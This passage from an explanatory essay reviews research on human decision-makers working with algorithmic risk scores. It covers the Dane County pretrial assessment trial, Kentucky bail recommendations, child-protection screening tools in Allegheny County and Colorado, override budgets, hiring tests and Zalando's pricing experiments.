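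*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports the trial's final results. The effect on decisions was clearest for high-risk defendants. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. But across all defendants, 28 percent were arrested again when the commissioner saw the score and 27 percent when the commissioner did not, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

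One likely reason is that bail decisions had little effect on defendants' behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on the decision. If the score changes 6 decisions in 100, and 5 percent of those defendants respond to the change, only about 3 defendants in 1,000 will behave differently, so even excellent advice could hardly have reduced crime.

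Without waiting for any of these results, the county planned to print the score for every eligible defendant from 3 January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### What the random split reveals

Ben-Michael and colleagues instead measured how often each decision matched what the defendant would do on a signature bond. This test does not depend on bail changing anyone's behaviour. Cash bail is a false positive if the defendant would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and a signature bond is a false negative if the defendant is arrested again.

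The false negatives are in the court's records, but the false positives are missing because of selective labels. To get around this, let FP be the share of all defendants who get cash bail needlessly, and TN the share who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble. FP + TN is then the share who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Since the county split the cases at random, this share should be the same in both halves, apart from chance. It follows that

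FP (score shown) − FP (score withheld) = TN (score withheld) − TN (score shown).

Everything on the right is on record. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants and 750 of them get signature bonds. Without the score, 180 of the 750 are arrested again and 570 are not. With the score, the figures are 160 and 590. So the score prevented 20 false negatives and 20 false positives, regardless of how many defendants would have avoided a new arrest on a signature bond.

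The total number of mistakes remains uncertain. In the half without the score, the 250 people given cash bail might all have behaved well, which would make 430 mistakes. At least 20 of them would have behaved well, because the other half shows that at least 590 people in every 1,000 would, so there were at least 200 mistakes. The random split therefore identifies the difference in mistakes between commissioners with and without the score, but gives only a range for each group's total.

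The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the commissioner's decision. This may not be strictly true, because lawyers on both sides saw the sheet and commissioners could mention it in court. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in bail. The official called it "a close call" and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." A defendant who hears this might behave differently, though probably not by much. Commissioners may also have learned from the printed sheets how the formula works and applied it when they had no sheet, which would make their decisions in the two halves of the trial more alike.

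### No clear benefit, but a wide margin of error

Showing commissioners the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant evidence that commissioners were right when they overrode the score.

The researchers' own calculations suggest that their estimates are imprecise, though they call them relatively precise. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, which makes the margin of error about 7 points in either direction. If the score prevented 5 mistakes in every 100 cases, a trial with 2,000 cases would have only a 30 percent chance of detecting the effect. With 5,000 cases, slightly more than the whole trial seems to contain, the chance would be 62 percent. So the score might have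 helped or harmed decisions by an amount that a court would care about.

The supplement also estimates when commissioners should see the score. The best rule would show it only when a defendant has the flag for violence and fairly high scores for both risks. This would reduce the rate of mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### What the score would have done alone

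The county never let the formula decide a case, so the trial can only put bounds on how well the formula would have performed. When the formula and the commissioner agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in performance comes from the cases where they disagree. The half without the score had 284 of these. In 195 of them, the formula recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the formula recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail, so nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond.

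Suppose 60 of the 195 were arrested again and 135 were not. The table compares the mistakes the formula would have made with those the commissioners made, under the two most extreme assumptions about the other 89.

| Formula compared with commissioners | All 89 would have offended | None of the 89 would have |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 135 more | 46 more |
| False negatives | 29 more | 60 fewer |
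| All mistakes | 164 more | 14 fewer |

In this example, the formula sets needless cash bail more often whatever the 89 would have done, but it is unclear whether it makes more mistakes in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the real outcomes and narrowed the range with information from both halves and about the defendants. Their results follow the same pattern. The formula alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioners, with no significant difference in false negatives.

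The difference in false positives was especially large for non-white defendants, and the formula also made significantly more mistakes overall for them. The results for white defendants and for women were unclear. The formula does not use race, but the people it would affect are disproportionately non-white. Non-white defendants made up 47 percent of the sample, in a county that is 84 percent white.

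The comparison also depends on how bad a false positive (a needless cash bail) is relative to a false negative. For new arrests, the commissioners are clearly better than the formula only if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad. Under the threshold rule from the first section, someone who uses that ratio should set cash bail only when the probability of a new arrest exceeds 1.78 / 2.78, or 64 percent. That is very lenient, since only 25 percent of defendants faced a new arrest. According to the supplement, anyone who thinks a false positive is more than about twice as bad should prefer never setting cash bail to relying on the commissioners. The case for the commissioners over the formula is therefore strongest for people who would nearly abolish cash bail. At the lower weights on false positives that the researchers tried, neither the commissioners nor the formula was clearly better.

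An earlier version of the study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), gives the corresponding weight as 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. The lower figure for violent crime is unsurprising, since only 5 percent of defendants were arrested for it. With that outcome, nearly all cash bail counts as a mistake, so the harsher decision-maker will almost automatically look worse.

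Counting mistakes in this way can also overstate how often cash bail is the correct decision. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, separate people whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent from people who would offend regardless. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for both groups. If only about 5 percent of defendants are in the first group, most of these "correct" decisions prevented no misconduct.

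### Why other studies favour the algorithm

These results seem to conflict with the studies of New York and of the mid-Atlantic city, where a tool beat about 90 percent of judges. The PSA is a simple points score, while the New York researchers used machine learning. That may explain the conflict with the New York study, but not with the mid-Atlantic one, whose tool also adds up points. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, perhaps because risk tools use only a few facts, such as age and criminal record.

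A simple tool may still suit one place better than another. In Dane County, people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. This is weaker evidence against the tool than it seems, because Danser and colleagues could count only people who had spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept in jail the high scorers most likely to miss court, the remaining ones would miss it less often than high scorers in general would if released.

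The decision in Dane County also differed from the one in the earlier studies. Those studies compared people who were free before trial with people in jail, whereas a Dane County defendant given cash bail might pay a few hundred dollars and leave. This helps to explain why the score had no effect on crime, but not why the formula would have set needless cash bail so often.

The threshold is a much better explanation. The formula recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while the commissioners set it for about 25 percent. The mid-Atlantic study removed this kind of difference by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. The Wisconsin comparison takes the county's threshold as given, and a harsh threshold can make a good ranking look bad. If the county raised the threshold until the formula recommended cash bail for only 25 percent, the formula might do as well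 as the commissioners or better. Researchers can use the method to test any such rule with the existing data.

Differences between the places may matter too. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the commissioners as a single decision-maker, so their results can't show how much individuals differed. Dane County's commissioners may happen to resemble the few mid-Atlantic judges who beat their tool. Sample size is a poor explanation for the formula's false positives, because that result was statistically significant, but it could well explain why the trial found no benefit from showing commissioners the score.

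Most of the conflict therefore seems to come from comparing different things. The Wisconsin trial gives a court good reason not to apply the county's formula automatically, but it does not show that the commissioners rank defendants better than the score does.

### A recommendation can share the blame

The printed sheet in Dane County gave both a prediction and a recommendation, so the trial can't separate their effects. A natural experiment in Kentucky can, because judges there already received each defendant's predicted risk when recommendations were introduced in June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. For high-risk defendants, they still received only the prediction.

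The judges already had the predictions, so this change should have had no effect if a recommendation matters only because it tells them about risk. Albright compared the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. The recommendation increased the share of defendants spared money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 percent. The relative increase was similar for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

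Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame for their decisions. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge. If the judge followed an official recommendation, some of the blame goes to the legislature that introduced it. A judge who departs from the recommendation may get more of the blame.

The threshold rule shows how this could change decisions. Suppose a judge regards a crime by someone released without money bail as four times as bad as needless bail, partly because of the publicity. The judge will then set money bail when the risk exceeds 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If the recommendation leads the judge to regard such a crime as only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 percent. The judge then releases defendants with a risk between 20 and 33 percent without money bail,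 despite having no new information about them.

The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature expected them to, or because it saved them effort. The remark at the Wisconsin hearing could reflect any of these motives.

The recommendation also widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Suppose judges in a mostly white county and judges in a county with many Black defendants each spare 25 percent of low-risk defendants from money bail. After the change, the share rises to 45 percent in the first county and 30 percent in the second. Black defendants will benefit less overall, even if each judge treats both races alike. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed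 areas may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover.

### Evidence from other courts

Other places that adopted the PSA have had conflicting results. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The Wisconsin supplement lists one unpublished study in which missed court dates fell from 30 to 24 percent after a reform, and another in which they eventually rose. These studies compare periods before and after a package of changes, so they can't isolate the effect of the score. Dane County also shortened the wait for a first hearing and sent more text reminders about court dates around the time of its trial, but those changes applied to both halves of the trial.

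In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, since judges may ignore even excellent advice. They conclude that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions so far. The Dane County trial fits that description, but the change in Kentucky was larger. Their review is not exhaustive, and most of its evidence comes from the United States.

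Judges may also be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score, and their response to a score may depend on the defendant's age. Albright cites Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of sentencing, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, as evidence of both. Race is not a legitimate reason to depart from a score, but age can be. Young people often get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may agree entirely with that prediction and still give a young defendant a shorter sentence because she considers him less to blame for what he did.

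## Child protection: hotline staff and a faulty risk score

A software fault at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave staff wrong risk scores for some families, whereas the court in the bail studies calculated scores correctly, as far as anyone knows. Researchers later worked out the correct scores for these families so they could test whether people are more likely to override a model when its score is wrong.

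The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. State law requires it to investigate every report of child abuse. Most reports allege neglect instead, and hotline staff decide which of these to investigate. An investigator then visits the home and may arrange help for the family or, in severe cases, ask a court to remove the child.

Staff could already look up county records, such as arrests and earlier child welfare cases, on the people named in a report. But *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that they had little guidance on how to use these records and never learned what happened to the families afterwards. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to summarise the records.

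### One number from 1 to 20

The first version of the tool used two models. One predicted whether the county would place a child in foster care within two years of investigating. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Each model scored every child in the family from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score. A screener recommended a decision before running the tool, and a supervisor who could see the score then made the final decision, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022).

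If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", meaning the county should investigate. Staff could still close the case with a supervisor's approval, but they needed no such approval to investigate a family with a score of 2.

### When the displayed score was wrong

The fault lay in the database queries that supplied the models with facts about each family. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier cases might appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, leaving out those where staff had no choice. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

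Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, which suggests that staff had good reason to send investigators.

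Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Below the top range, they investigated families whose scores were too high about as often as families correctly given the same score. They also investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled mandatory. One possible reason is that when a score omits an earlier case, screeners can find that case in the records, but no particular fact alerts them when a score should have been lower.

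Staff who ignored the score altogether would have produced a similar pattern, because they would have relied on the same records that the correct score was based on. But the tool did change decisions. Among families whose correct score would have made them mandatory cases, the county investigated 58 percent before the tool was introduced and 71 percent afterwards, although the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent. Yet within this group the displayed number made little difference. Staff investigated about as often when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low as when the mandatory label appeared. The tool may have encouraged them to read the records more carefully, whatever number it displayed.

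The recalculated scores are not a perfect standard either. County records change as a case develops, for example when staff name a different suspect. If staff decided to investigate a family and the investigation added worrying facts to its file, the recalculated score would rise as a result, and staff would seem to have foreseen the higher score. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have affected scores less than the fault did.

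### Correcting a case without finding the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff could correct the scores because they still had information from the phone call and the original records. These staff had also learned to interpret the records before the tool existed. Someone who joined later and had always worked with a score might check the records less carefully.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores. If it had, a screener might have noticed the fault by seeing "no earlier cases" listed as a reason when the file contained three. But the listed reasons might also have persuaded the screener that they did not need to open the file.

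Staff seem to have corrected many decisions without realising that the software was broken. As with the surgeon's payslip, reporting the discrepancy would have helped more people than correcting one case. An agency can make reporting easier by asking staff to record which fact the score seems to have missed. It can also recalculate a sample of scores every night and compare them with the ones on screen, which requires no special insight.

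### Black and white families

Over half of the reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, although only 13.5 percent of residents are Black. Cheng and colleagues estimated that if the county investigated every family with a score of 15 or more and no others, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would be 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

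After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found a gap of 17.9 points for the score alone and 7.1 points for staff. The last row below uses their figures to show a stricter rule.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
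|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Mandatory label alone | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The automatic rule would also have investigated many more families than staff did, so part of the difference comes from its threshold, as in the Wisconsin bail trial. But the threshold is unlikely to explain all of it, because investigating only the mandatory cases would have covered just over half as many children as staff investigated and still left a gap of 11.7 points.

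Staff told Cheng and colleagues that they looked at a family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by one of the study's researchers, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents used drugs. The worker thought a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

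Meehl would have been wary of that reason. The model can estimate from thousands of families how much an old conviction matters, unlike a rare fact that its designers overlooked. The worker has a better case if the disagreement is about the goal. The model predicts foster care, while the worker wants to know whether a child is in danger now. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, found that hotline staff treated some cases as high-risk when a model trained to predict foster care did not. A child may need help without needing to leave home, and an agency that followed such a model too closely would mostly visit families it expected to separate.

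The corrected data also changed the accuracy result. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff were right for 46.5 percent. In the second, the score was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer drew a clear conclusion about which was more accurate. They also pointed out that an investigation can affect whether a child enters foster care, and that staff were not trying to predict the outcomes used to judge their accuracy.

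Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical", because the county never intended to use the tool without staff. They used reports from 2010 to 2020 to study what happened when the county introduced the tool. Before then, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 percentage points, mainly among families with high scores. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly half.

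Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead the research programme behind tools of this kind, so they have a stake in the result. But the two findings can both be true. Staff prevented the large racial gap that automatic decisions would have produced, and the score may have made staff more consistent about high-risk families of either race.

### Withholding the score in Colorado

None of the Allegheny studies used a holdout, but a large county in Colorado used one to test a similar tool developed by Vaithianathan and colleagues. From November 2020 to March 2022, the county withheld the score for a random share of families, the model-off group. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) compared the results for 4,681 children.

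Teams of about six people met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They heard the details of the call and could then look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care, unless the family was in the model-off group. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent risk, and 20 meant 48 percent. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation. Team members knew this and could decide as they wished. They wrote down the score in 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

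Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 visits per 100 children rather than 17 (p = 0.068). They also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046), and 0.6 percent of them had extremely high values on this index, compared with 1.5 percent of the other children.

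Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they saw the score. Seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. They seem to have chosen differently among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 percent when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also went on to suffer less harm when the team had seen the score.

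The score also seems to have reduced a racial disparity. Without it, teams investigated low-scoring Black children 43 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, a gap that almost disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the effect was smaller and statistically uncertain when the researchers added hospital records of race.

### How people and a score could do better together

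A score based on history uses different information from a person who has heard the call. Suppose a team can visit 20 of 100 children. Of the 100, 20 have both a troubling history and a worrying new allegation, and 30 percent of these will come to serious harm without a visit. Another 20 have only the history and 20 have only the allegation, and the risk in each of these groups is 10 percent. The other 40 have neither.

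If the team looks only at history, it has to pick 20 of the 40 children with a troubling history. On average, half of those 20 will also have a worrying allegation, so the visits will reach 10 × 30% + 10 × 10% = 4 children who would otherwise come to harm. Looking only at the allegation gives the same result. A team that uses both history and allegation can visit the 20 children at highest risk and reach 20 × 30% = 6.

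This can't be the whole explanation in Colorado, because the teams there would then have investigated more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new allegation. When teams had the score, their meeting notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to mention timing, such as whether a problem was new. The benefits also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

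The trial could not include a group in which investigations depended on the score alone, because state law requires some investigations and rules out others whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the score's favour, that children whom staff had investigated but whose scores fell below that cutoff would have been no worse off without an investigation. Even under this assumption, teams with the score did at least about as well as the score alone, but the difference was too uncertain to show that they did better.

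### Doubts about the Colorado result

The evidence that the score reduced harm is promising but fragile. All six kinds of hospital visit became less common, though none of the changes was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. When they counted each relevant visit only once, the reduction was 13 percent and the p-value rose to 0.10. The score had no detectable effect on new reports or removals from home, although the trial was too small to detect moderate changes in removals.

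Software errors affected this study too. The county's partner overwrote some of the random assignments, and the researchers dropped 238 children whose original group they could not recover. An attempted repair then made large groups of siblings without a listed mother more likely to receive a score. Three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of joining the group without scores, rather than one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for this, and the main result held in several checks. They also corrected two results from earlier drafts. One of those results had made the evidence for smaller health disparities seem much stronger than it was.

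In some cases, a team tried to look up a score but the system failed to supply it. The children in these cases fared no better than those in the model-off group, which suggests that the score itself made the difference, rather than the extra attention of taking part in a trial.

### How many overrides to allow

Overrides can protect children or expose them to harm, so an agency might want to limit their number. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides. In the paper's model, a rule gives scarce help to the neediest household, and a caseworker can override it when another household would benefit more.

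Let G be the benefit of overriding the rule today, τ the number of decisions left, including today's, and k the number of overrides left. V(τ, k) is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from that position. The best policy is to override when

G ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1).

The right-hand side is the value of saving the override for later. When two decisions and one override remain, it equals the expected benefit of the caseworker overriding the last decision.

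Suppose the rule is wrong half the time, and overriding a mistake gains 10 points. The expected benefit of waiting is 5 points, so the caseworker should use the override the first time the rule is wrong. Now suppose that overriding gains 2 points for nine in ten mistakes and 82 points for one in ten. The expected benefit of waiting is still 5 points, so the caseworker should not use the override to gain only 2. Caseworkers should save overrides when a few mistakes are disastrous, as they can be in child protection. Doubling every benefit would change neither decision, because the benefit of waiting would double too.

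Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers departed from the usual placement more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, as the model predicts when benefits are fairly similar. The researchers note that staffing and intake schedules could also explain this pattern. They also had to infer the usual placement from past decisions, because caseworkers had no formula to follow.

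The model takes the size of the allowance as given and assumes that caseworkers recognise a beneficial override, so a larger allowance never makes outcomes worse. A real agency has to consider mistaken overrides. If each correct override gains 10 points, each mistaken one loses 10, and every override takes supervisor time worth 1 point, then 100 overrides with 60 correct produce a net gain of 600 − 400 − 100 = 100 points. With only 50 correct, they produce a net loss of 100. For staff like the judges whose overrides do worse than chance, the best allowance may be close to zero.

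To estimate these numbers, the agency could investigate a random sample of the high-scoring cases that staff want to close. This would show how often closing them would have been a mistake, but investigators would visit some families unnecessarily.

A strict quota on overrides would be dangerous during a malfunction. If an agency allows 50 overrides a month and a fault produces 200 wrong recommendations that month, staff who spot every one will still have to follow 150 of them. It would be safer to let staff keep overriding the model and inspect it when the number of overrides is unusual. Allegheny County's approval rule is closer to this, since it makes some overrides harder without capping their number.

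### The tool today and its critics

The county still used the tool in screening when Rittenhouse and colleagues described it in 2026. By default, a high score leads to a recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override. A second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped data on public assistance and added birth records. Counties in Colorado and California have adopted similar tools. By 2021, 26 states had at least considered using predictive models in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey reported in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Los Angeles County and Illinois had dropped privately developed models after brief trials because of their high error rates and secrecy.

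Some critics, including the writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, worry that governments will eventually automate these decisions to save money. County leaders say that the tool never decides on its own. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* objects to the tool even when staff make the decisions, because it complicates their work and leaves them to correct its biases. The glitch study gives this complaint some support, since staff who corrected for wrong scores were doing work that the tool had created.

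Other critics object that public agencies hold more records on poor families than on rich ones, who can pay for private help. A model trained on these records may wrongly count a family's use of public services as a sign of danger to its children. Removing data on public assistance solves only part of this problem, because child welfare records also depend on whom people reported and whom the county chose to investigate.

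## Hiring and pricing: managers who overrule the computer

A company can see how long each new employee stays and how much each product earns, whereas a child protection team rarely learns whether it made the right decision. The company's records make it easier to judge managers who overrule a model, but they don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

### A job test at 15 companies

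Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hire people for simple work similar to data entry, grading standardised tests or answering calls. Half of the employees with a recorded departure left within 99 days, after several weeks of training. An outside firm sold the companies an online test of skills, personality and responses to work situations. An algorithm turned the answers into a score of green, yellow or red, and 48 percent of applicants scored green. Hiring managers had each applicant's score, CV and interview, and could hire whomever they preferred.

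The companies introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites that had started testing with sites that had not. Testing lengthened the average hire's time in the job by about 25 percent and raised the share of hires who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points.

The researchers examined how often each manager overruled the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. If a manager with 10 green and 10 yellow applicants for five jobs hires four greens and one yellow, six greens go unhired, which makes six exceptions. The maximum would be 5 × 10 = 50, if the manager hired five yellows, so the exception rate is 6 / 50, or 12 percent. The average rate was 22 percent.

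Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with employment about 6 percent shorter. If managers had overruled the test only when an interview taught them something useful, those who made the most exceptions would have been the best informed, and their hires should have stayed longer. The result therefore suggests that managers also overruled the test without such information. Some exceptions may still have been wise, since the comparison measures only the net effect of good and bad ones.

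### What else could explain the early departures

Nobody assigned exception rates at random, so the managers who made many exceptions may have faced harder conditions. An unpleasant workplace might both attract poor managers and drive employees away. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers at the same site who chose from similar groups of applicants.

The data also don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the manager wrongly appears to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when this is less likely to happen.

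A manager might also have met an unusually weak set of green applicants. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and who got a job in a later one. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than the red one, and yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, which could be due to chance. These late hires fill part of the selective-labels gap, but people still available months later may not be typical of everyone the managers rejected.

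Finally, managers might have chosen people they expected to leave sooner but work faster. The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The case against these managers' overrides is therefore good, but it concerns simple jobs that people do alone. The managers did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. A manager choosing someone for a complicated job on their own team may have more useful private information and get better feedback.

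### Interviewing applicants whom screeners had rejected

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) avoids most of these problems by using a coin flip. A large company received about 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs. Screeners normally read the CVs and decided whom to interview. The company trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer, based on education, work history and the words in each CV. Over roughly a year, the model gave about 800 applicants at least a 10 percent chance of an offer.

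The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of these 800 and put the other half through the usual screening. This random acceptance sample tested human screeners' rejections rather than a model's. Screeners and interviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the files of automatically selected applicants looked as if a screener had chosen them.

Screeners chose to interview about 50 percent of the applicants left to them. In the other half, about 80 percent were interviewed, and most of the rest had already withdrawn. With 400 people in each half, the coin flip would have added about 120 interviews with people the screeners would have rejected. Cowgill divided the increase in offers by the increase in interviews, the same correction as in the South African loan experiment, and found that 37 percent of these people passed.

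These candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass their interviews than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by the code they wrote. Lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer's work, and the productivity figure covers only people who passed the interviews and took the job.

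The rejected candidates did better than the ones everybody liked. If the screeners had known something useful that the model didn't, the candidates they approved should have done better. They seem to have undervalued people without a referral, a degree from an elite college or previous experience, and the gains came from such candidates. Their mistakes were fairly simple, since a formula with a few variables could reproduce 70 to 90 percent of the model's advantage, although Cowgill doubts that anyone would have found the right weights without building the larger model first.

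The coin flip applied only to applicants the model approved, so the company learned nothing about applicants whom both the model and the screeners rejected. Some of them may have been excellent engineers.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

The model didn't repeat the screeners' prejudices, even though the company trained it on the results of their choices. Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were inconsistent.

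Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose between an applicant from a famous college and one from an ordinary college, and that 20 percent of the famous-college applicants and 60 percent of the others would pass an interview. The company's records show who received an offer but not who had an interview, so an applicant nobody interviewed looks the same as one who failed the interview.

The recruiters prefer famous colleges but don't always follow their preference. In 100 choices, they interview 70 applicants from famous colleges, of whom 14 get offers, and 30 from ordinary colleges, of whom 18 do. A model trained to predict offers will correctly favour the ordinary colleges, because their applicants got more offers in total. If the recruiters are more consistent and interview 80 applicants from famous colleges and 20 from ordinary ones, the offers will be 16 and 12. The model will then pick the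 famous college every time, and the ordinary-college applicants, who are better, will lose the 20 interviews they used to get.

Let q be the share of choices in which recruiters pick the better type of applicant, p₁ the chance that this type passes, and p₀ the chance that the other type does. The model learns to prefer the better type when q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀, or

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

In the example, that is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 percent. The model requires less inconsistency when the two types differ more.

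The argument works only if the inconsistency is unrelated to an applicant's quality. It could come from a recruiter's mood or from which recruiter opened the file. If recruiters picked only the best applicants from ordinary colleges, their success would make the whole group look better than it is.

When a model makes every screening decision, the next model can no longer learn from recruiters' inconsistent choices. Stripe had a similar problem when its first model blocked the fraud that its second model needed to learn from. A company that automates its screening can instead accept some applicants at random, which is also more efficient because the company can choose which applicants to learn about.

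### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

In hiring, the managers' mistakes seem to have outweighed the benefit of their private information. The results for prices are more mixed. At Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, an algorithm uses a forecast of how many items would sell at each price to set a discount of up to 70 percent for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can cut a price further but cannot raise it. They often follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they apply the same discount in every country, even where customers would have paid more.

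Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, describe two experiments in which Zalando blocked these discounts for randomly chosen groups of products. The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the worse half of the managers' discounts, ranked by comparing the forecast profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change how they worked.

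The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked managers' discounts whatever their rank. About 7 percent of the listings had approved discounts that managers had proposed, and the table covers only those listings.

| Discounts that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit | Plausible range for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worst-ranked half | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
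| Second experiment, all | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment, lower-ranked half | −27% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment, higher-ranked half | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

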